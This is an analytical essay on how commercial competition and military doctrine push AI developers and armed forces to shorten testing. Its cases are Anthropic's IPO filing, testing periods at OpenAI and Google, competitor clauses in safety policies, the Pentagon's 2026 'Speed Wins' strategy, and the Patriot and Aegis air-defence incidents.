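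Anthropic has less leeway with its computing contracts than with its investors, because many of the payments fall due even if customers want less AI than it expects, as CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* explains. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that this leaves out another $150–175 billion in likely payments under agreements with no fixed amount. Reports from October give lower totals because they count the contracts differently. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. It will also pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

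CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the dates when the money is due, so readers can compare the commitments with what Anthropic has.

| | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | 131.9 |
| Anthropic's share of the proceeds from the listing | 79.4 |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | 67.8 |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | 69.8 |
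| Commitments due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | 377.7 |
| Commitments due after 2030 | 447.9 |

The money Anthropic had in September would cover the first year's commitments almost twice over. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, or 1.7 times its current revenue, not counting staff pay. A six-week delay to one model would not endanger the company, but a year or two of weak models might. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's own warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default, because its customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of its infrastructure costs the same however little they use.

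Anthropic owes Amazon the same fixed payment whether it launches a model in March or in May. The contracts still add pressure because they make revenue lost to a delay harder to absorb.

Anthropic signed its long-term computing contracts partly because of its rivals. It competes for chips with larger companies that can outbid it, and capacity rented at short notice is expensive. CNN Chile reports that $5 billion of short-term computing was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company that fears its competitors will take the available chips therefore has good reason to sign early and for many years. The payments then create internal pressure to keep moving fast even if those competitors slow down, much as the Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed.

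Investors have little formal power over Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems. He added that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

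OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that legal control is enough to restrain a company. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him over a particular launch, so the episode is only indirect evidence about haste. But it suggests that directors need the support of staff and investors if they want to stop a company from doing something profitable.

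### New models, revenue and release dates

Anthropic says in a draft of its IPO prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

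The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that replaces its models every few months mostly sells recent ones, so it will earn most of its money from them. To know how much a delay would cost, we would need to know how many customers would have left if the old model had stayed on sale for another two months.

Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contract, which makes it easier for them to leave, and five customers account for a quarter of its revenue, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September 2026, two months after OpenAI made a fivefold cut. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled 13 per cent of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received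 nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's users spent, which suggests that many people will pay for a better model but will use a cheap one when it is good enough.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter and by about 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a run of models that people liked less than OpenAI's, and he expects Opus 5.5, released in September, to reverse it. If he is right, a weak model slows revenue growth within a few months. Growth of 145 per cent a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway, so the models may explain only part of the slowdown.

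Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Saini and Wang describe the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which present safeguards would not be enough. This explanation is consistent with what Amodei wrote, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, because it places the slowdown after the models that the company needed to sell before its listing. Neither point shows that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 less than it would have liked.

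In its prospectus, Anthropic states the conflict more plainly. It warns investors, in a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept fewer limits. This is the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team's score is its capability minus its safety. But the warning describes only a possibility, and companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that long lists are common.

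A specific delay is better evidence that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's parameters, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a month's delay leaves a company with a model that handles tasks about 16 per cent shorter than it otherwise would. But theft would also have hurt Anthropic's business, so this delay was easier to accept than holding back a finished model because of a risk to other people would be.

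Safety work also competes for chips and staff. Wang and Soni report that safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July 2026. The company called this work "resource-intensive" in the draft prospectus and said its financial returns were unclear. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Ten months later, after the team had broken up, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

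Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is more worrying. He thinks Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that the company is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, investors would be paying for the development that Amodei most wants to slow down.

### How long companies test

OpenAI provides the clearest record of testing periods over time. It spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. Employees told the newspaper that managers had set the launch date and sent out invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

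OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing group told the Post that a week had been enough but that the company would not do it that way again.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to announce before Google, which was part of the reason for the date. The Journal also reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated persuasion "medium", which was still low enough for release under its rules.

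In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, when it had once given them months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model much more capable than GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Former employees also complained that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

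OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released.

Automation could explain much of the change. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that has already tested a similar model knows where to look. Companies also release models more often now, and each is usually a smaller step from the last, so total testing time per year may have fallen much less than testing time per model. Automation does not so easily replace a tester who finds something nobody had thought to look for, as apparently happened with GPT-4 in its third month.

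These reports partly answer whether OpenAI's testing became shorter only after others had caught up. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when no other company had released a comparable model. The one-week tests of GPT-4o came about two months after Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4. We would expect this pattern if competitors caused the haste, and the choice of date for GPT-4o supports the same explanation. But the comparison covers only a few models from one company. OpenAI's commercial business had also grown greatly in between, so the pressure may have come as much from customers and investors as from Anthropic and Google.

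Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future models may come so quickly that it lacks the time to evaluate them and build safeguards. It adds that AI's own contribution to research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company can always make time by waiting, so the warning implies that Anthropic may not be willing to wait.

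### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before it hurried to release one. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, two of the engineers who built it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it, but executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google opened only a small, tightly restricted trial of LaMDA in August 2022.

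OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers at first defended their caution, telling staff in December that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a small start-up's, CNBC reported. But the New York Times soon reported that Google had declared a "code red". It then reported that the company planned to present more than 20 new products in 2023 and had created a "green lane" to speed up the ethical review of AI products.

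Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An answer from Bard in the promotional material contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Bloomberg reported that employees who had tried Bard before its release called it a "pathological liar" and asked Google not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed such products, had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it on to senior managers, who had decided on a limited, experimental launch.

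Google's case comes close to supplying the missing counterfactual, which is how a company would act without pressure from a rival's product. For about two years, Google had a capable chatbot, no competitor had released one, and Google chose to wait. After ChatGPT came out, it moved sooner and reviewed faster. A technological imperative cannot easily explain this change, because Google already had the technology.

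Google also learned from ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, that people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. It might have hurried even if it had learned this another way, such as from a successful trial of its own. Competition and evidence of demand both fit what happened. They would predict different behaviour if ChatGPT had flopped, in which case Google would presumably have gone on waiting.

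Safety was only one reason for Google's earlier caution. The company earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly threatened that income. Google therefore had a commercial reason to hold the product back until a competitor threatened the same income, and then a commercial reason to push it forward. A profitable incumbent may be slow for reasons that have little to do with responsibility, and its caution can disappear once it stands to lose more money by waiting than by releasing a product.

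Anthropic also held back a chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's managers had hurried to launch ChatGPT in part because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, the rush began partly because OpenAI feared a rival that was delaying its own release.

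### OpenAI's "code red"

Three years later OpenAI was the company under pressure. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. He told employees to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Those responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call.

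OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and 29 days after GPT-5.1. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had refused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in preparation for many months and that the "code red" had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

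Technology explains little of this. Gemini 3 was a better model of a kind OpenAI already knew how to build, but OpenAI's position relative to Google had changed. Altman also gave up near-term income by postponing advertising, even though he had said a month earlier that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A company worried only about its next payment would probably not have done that. He seems to have been protecting the size of ChatGPT's user base, because later revenue and investors' willingness to keep funding the company both depended on it.

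The episode is weaker evidence of haste than Google's. The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, and nobody has shown that OpenAI dropped a safety test because of the memo. The "code red" moved people between projects and delayed some products.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

AI companies have made allowances for competitors in the policies meant to restrain them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards a model needs before release. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its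 safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard protects people only if nobody can get round it. Suppose a competitor releases an unprotected model that helps people make a dangerous pathogen. Anyone who wants that help can get it from the competitor, so blocking it in OpenAI's model achieves less than before, but still costs OpenAI money and annoys scientists with legitimate questions.

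This argument works better for some dangers than for others. A second unprotected model adds little danger if the first is just as capable and easy to use. It adds much more if it is better, cheaper or already used by hundreds of millions of people. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, a rival's carelessness does nothing to reduce the harm that model could do, so a second uncontrolled system makes the situation worse.

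If several companies have such a clause, one careless developer can release the others from their requirements without any of them breaking its own rules. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as comparable and whether the overall risk has increased. The clauses allow a company to lower its safeguards when a competitor is careless, but none of these policies obliges it to raise them when a competitor is more careful.

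Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further than OpenAI's framework by tying each level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company would have to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, calls this pause "implicit" because it followed from how the policy worked and was not a separate promise. It also notes that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. According to one long-standing critic, employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast".

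The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Under that version, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. It no longer promises to stop for lack of safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

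*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic loosened its safety policy at a higher valuation each time. Anthropic's valuation rose throughout these years, so any change to the policy would have come at a higher one, and the pattern cannot show that investors were the cause. The clauses are better evidence of the cause, since they mention competitors and not shareholders. But a company would hardly write into its safety policy that it might lower its standards to please investors, so the wording cannot rule out investor pressure.

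The change matters because significant leads are rare. If a lead typically lasts weeks, a promise to pause only when well ahead will seldom apply. Anthropic's prospectus takes a similar position on slowing down. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise on listing day to take as long as necessary, unless he meant only the time each model needs to pass Anthropic's own checks.

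### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts employees and customers, and its competitors copy it to avoid losing them. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

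The mechanism is plausible because only a few thousand people have the skills that frontier developers want, and a company that loses them slows down. If it works, the fear of falling behind that leads companies to shorten tests could also lead them to fund better ones. The spread of safety policies is some evidence for it. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy of September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, governments were asking for such policies at the same time. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish them, so recruitment was at most one cause among several.

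Clauses about competitors have spread between companies' safety policies in much the same way. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had one, Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its measures might depend on what other developers did, and OpenAI added a clause in April 2025. Companies that copy one another's precautions can also copy the exceptions to them.

Customers seem to be a weaker force than recruits. Anthropic tells investors that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. A business wants a model that does not delete its files or leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

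Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to build the most capable models to set an example from the front, and that this "induces others both to race to superintelligence, and to ‘the top.’" He considers Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate, so in his view the world gets a faster race in exchange for improvements that do not go far enough. He also doubts the reasons candidates give for wanting to work at Anthropic, because they know what it likes to hear and may name a practice that had little to do with their decision.

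Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes the last concession as a reason not to lead. The disagreement therefore depends on two things nobody has measured: how much more influence a company gains by being first instead of second, and how much faster everyone else moves because of it.

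Anthropic replies that somebody will lead in any case. It argues that making AI safe requires work on the most powerful models. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this position a paradox, since more powerful models are also more likely to behave dangerously. If another company would have reached the same capability at the same time, Anthropic adds its good practices and little extra speed. The launch of ChatGPT is evidence against this assumption, because Anthropic may have hastened it merely by working on a chatbot that it had decided not to release.

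## Strategic doctrine and military organisation

Armed forces don't compete for customers, and most go decades without fighting an equally strong opponent, so their decisions depend heavily on what their leaders believe about how wars are won. If official doctrine holds that the side that moves first wins, officers will hurry even when there is no new technology and no rival has done anything new.

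Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, treats doctrine as the part of a state's security policy that determines which military means it uses and how. An offensive doctrine aims to disarm the enemy, a defensive one to deny him what he wants, and a deterrent one to punish him for attacking. Posen gives two reasons why offensive doctrines feed arms races. Governments that expect a first strike to end a war quickly and cheaply will spend heavily on the ability to strike first. They also feel more threatened by any growth in a rival's forces and react more strongly to it.

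In Richardson's equations, the first reason raises g, the constant pressure to build, and the second raises k, the reaction to the rival's arms. If new doctrines raised k from 0.3 to 0.4 in the earlier example, each country would settle at 10 units of arms instead of 5, even though only beliefs had changed.

### The cult of the offensive

The standard historical case is the European belief before 1914 that attacking was an advantage, which Jervis traced to Prussia's quick victories. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) points out that the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown that new weapons greatly helped defenders. Yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

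Some of the arguments for attack were weak. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation leaves out that defenders can fire from trenches at men crossing open ground.

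The doctrine made small delays look disastrous. In the July 1914 crisis, the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise because every hour made the situation worse.

Van Evera argues that a state gains by moving first only if it can start in secret, the secret start changes the ratio of forces, and the new ratio lets it conquer or hold territory that it otherwise could not. If any of these conditions fails, the state can wait. Doctrine affected whether officers believed the third condition was met. Those who believed in attack thought that a slight advantage in numbers would let one army overrun another, but the weapons of 1914 made that unlikely.

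Van Evera admits there is little direct evidence of leaders' motives, so he infers them from what leaders wrote about short delays and from the fact that governments hid some of their preparations. Railways also contributed to the haste, because they could bring an army to the border within days, and even a purely defensive state would want its troops there first. But a government that trusted its defences could have lost twelve miles of territory without expecting to lose the war.

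Leaders' warnings could also limit their own choices. German officials sometimes admitted in private that the country was in less danger than they told the public. But the public believed the warnings, and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg complained that extreme nationalists were making any reasonable foreign policy impossible.

Lieber rejects much of this account in *The New History of World War I*. He uses newly available documents to argue that German leaders went to war to dominate Europe, expected a long and bloody conflict, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, Germany's speed in 1914 was part of a deliberate plan rather than the result of false hopes of an easy victory. His argument does less to explain Joffre's warning, since the French had reason to fear a late start whatever Germany's motives were. Scholars still disagree about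 the war's origins, according to a review roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians. It is plausible that doctrine caused haste in 1914, but the case is too uncertain to be strong evidence on its own.

### Why armed forces might prefer attack

If the technology favoured defence, something else must explain why so many armies chose to attack. Snyder (1989) concludes in *The Ideology of the Offensive* that doctrine can be destabilising even when weapons are not, because it may respond more to a military organisation's needs than to the available technology.

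In France, for example, politicians wanted to rely more on reservists and short-term conscripts. Many officers thought such troops could only defend, so a doctrine of attack gave the army a reason to keep the long-serving professional force it preferred.

Posen offers a more general explanation for why armies favour attack. They try to limit uncertainty, and they face an unusual amount of it because they seldom fight wars. Attacking reduces it, since the attacker chooses the time and place and can follow its own plan. Attack also requires larger and more complex forces, which justifies bigger budgets and gives officers grounds for keeping civilians out of the details. A Niskanen Center summary of a later essay by Posen adds that doctrine helps leaders hold an idle organisation together and show civilian officials what resources it needs.

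But Posen found that these organisational motives explained less than the balance of power between states. When the threat from abroad grew, civilians intervened. In the 1930s the Royal Air Force preferred bombers, and British ministers pushed it to build the fighter defences it needed in 1940. Scott Sagan made a related objection to Snyder in 1986. He argued that Russia planned an early attack on Germany because it had to stop Germany from defeating Russia's ally France first. On this view, the offensive plans resulted from alliances, not from the self-interest of generals.

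In *Imagining war*, Kier argues that armed forces do not inherently prefer attack, and that each one's culture determines how it responds to limits set by civilians. After the French parliament cut conscription to one year in 1928, the army concluded that it could only defend, because it believed that short-service soldiers could not attack. The same belief had supported an offensive doctrine before 1914.

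Kier also blames French and British doctrine for the defeat of 1940. Porch disputes this in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*. He thinks the two countries' doctrines were adequate but their forces carried them out badly. His objection also applies to official AI strategies, because an order to hurry causes haste only if people obey it.

### American strategy

The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 contains more than 90 recommendations, few with deadlines. Most concern the civilian economy: removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American technology. For the armed forces, the plan calls for aggressive adoption of AI, a virtual proving ground for testing autonomous systems, and priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

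The plan also calls for military AI to be secure and reliable. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and it recommends research into the problem.

Six months later, Hegseth was willing to accept more of this risk. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, issued his AI strategy. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he states that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January.

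The strategy launches seven projects and requires a first demonstration of each within six months, by July 2026. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models.

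Hegseth also wants the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. The best public model on Epoch's index has changed about every seven weeks. A unit that always switched to it on the thirtieth day would use it for less than three weeks before the next one appeared. One tester of GPT-4 said that it took two months of work to find some of the model's dangerous capabilities. The department can rely partly on the developer's pre-release tests, but those may not cover military uses.

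Several orders in the strategy weaken checks directly. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not set by law. American law still requires realistic operational testing of major weapons before full-rate production, but software tools have much less protection. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered cuts that left the Pentagon's operational testing office with about half its staff.

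Officials must report how quickly they deploy systems, how long operations take, how much the systems are used and how they affect missions. Usage and mission results will largely decide which projects get more money. The unclassified strategy requires no comparable count of errors or accidents. A programme manager who spends an extra month on testing therefore risks a poor report and a smaller budget, regardless of what China does.

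Comparing the total risks of slowness and misalignment also does little to settle how long to test a particular system. Even if a slow army is in more danger than one with imperfect AI, two more weeks of testing could be worthwhile, depending on what faults they might reveal and how much harm the delay would do. A system that recommends targets will need a different amount of testing from one that summarises supply records, but Hegseth applies the same ranking of risks to both.

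The strategy reverses the emphasis of earlier American policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles under which AI systems should have well-defined uses, be tested throughout their life cycles and allow people to switch them off. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, but he did not explicitly repeal those principles. The memorandum's section on "responsible AI" is mainly about political bias in models and limits that suppliers place on lawful military use.

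Snyder's and Posen's theories only partly fit this case. In both, officers promote a doctrine that suits their organisation. Here a political appointee is trying to impose speed on an organisation he considers too slow. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Even so, the office in charge of AI gains authority over other units' data, and suppliers gain a customer that promises to buy each new model quickly.

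### Chinese strategy

China's main strategies have longer deadlines. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set targets for the size of the core AI industry, rising to 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) in 2030. The plan encouraged the use of civilian AI in military command, war games and equipment. It also called for AI to be safe and controllable, and for the country to be able to assess AI's safety by 2025.

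In August 2025 China's State Council issued guidelines for the AI+ initiative, with a target of over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines warn about opaque models and false outputs but also ask officials to tolerate failed trials. They therefore encourage quick adoption more than building the most powerful model. Local officials with a 70 per cent target have more reason to count installed systems than to ask how well they were tested.

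China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes future war as "intelligentized". It divides modernisation into three stages, starting with machines, followed by information networks and then AI that helps to command forces and guide crewless weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2020 the Communist Party ordered the PLA to develop all three together. The PLA has goals for 2027, its centenary, and for 2035 and the middle of the century, but these cover military modernisation as a whole and do not show when any particular AI system must be ready.

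Some Chinese military writers expect a "battlefield singularity", the point at which machines make war too fast for human thought. Others are cautious. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, an American analyst, reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts and found many worries about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces is another reason to hesitate before handing decisions to software.

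| Strategy | What it orders | Main dates | Position on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Less regulation, faster construction, aggressive military adoption | Few fixed dates | Wants secure and reliable military AI; recommends research on unpredictable models |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Seven projects and rapid use of commercial models | New models within 30 days of release; demonstrations by July 2026 | Accepts imperfect alignment; allows waivers of rules not set by law |
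| China's AI plan, 2017 | Leadership in AI research and industry, with military use of civilian AI | 2020, 2025, 2030 | Calls for safe and controllable AI |
| AI Plus, 2025 | AI throughout the economy, public services and government | 70% adoption by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Warns of opaque and false outputs; tolerates failed trials |
| PLA "intelligentized" warfare | AI in command, and crewless weapons | 2027, 2035, mid-century | No public ranking of speed above reliability |

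Public documents make for an uneven comparison of the United States and China. Hegseth openly stated a trade-off that another government might make in secret, and the PLA publishes much less about its orders than the Pentagon does. On the published evidence, though, the American military strategy is the clearest example of doctrine that calls for less checking.

### Decision advantage

The military case for speed rests on "decision advantage", which means understanding a situation and acting on it before the enemy can respond. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy was subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage".

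Speed can matter. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes. Finding and identifying it takes 10 minutes, a commander takes 15 to approve a strike, and a missile fired at it needs 10 to arrive, which is five minutes too late. If AI helps the commander decide in 5 minutes, the missile arrives with five minutes to spare.

Cutting the decision from five minutes to five seconds would add little, because the missile would already have arrived in time, and it would remove nearly five minutes in which someone might notice that the launcher was really a fuel lorry. But if the enemy responds by moving its launchers every 20 minutes, the search and the flight use up all the time, and the commander has to approve the strike instantly or in advance. When each side tries to gain time, both can end up with less time to check.

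Scharre warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI could make war faster and more violent, and escalation harder to control. Financial markets offer a limited comparison. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Prices soon recovered and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but a government cannot undo a missile strike.

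People may also stop making real decisions while formally remaining in charge. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that systems that reduce people's mental work also encourage them to hand over judgment. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine too readily automation bias.

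A commander cannot easily correct a badly designed system in battle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy manipulation to design. It argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Hegseth, by contrast, wants operators to try systems early and send back feedback "within days not years". Early use can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, but it works best for software that developers can correct quickly and whose failures do little harm.

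### Patriot and Aegis

Doctrine can change how people use similar machines, as it has with two American air-defence systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify them and guide missiles to intercept them, and can fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services use them.

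The Army relied more on automation in its Patriot missile defence system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said Patriot training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. The system also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, so operators had learned to react quickly and trust it.

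In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. In a third case, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. CSET notes that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the mistaken target. In both shootdowns, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile, which made the decision look more urgent than it was. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed human and technical failures, including displays, software and operating methods that did not suit the mission.

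The Navy preferred human judgment. Several sailors could help identify an object on Aegis radar, even when the system was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might not be working properly.

The Navy's preference did not prevent the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from making a much deadlier mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

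| | Patriot, 2003 | Aegis, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Service's preference | Automatic operation | Human judgment |
| What the system reported | Friendly aircraft as missiles | A civilian aircraft, correctly |
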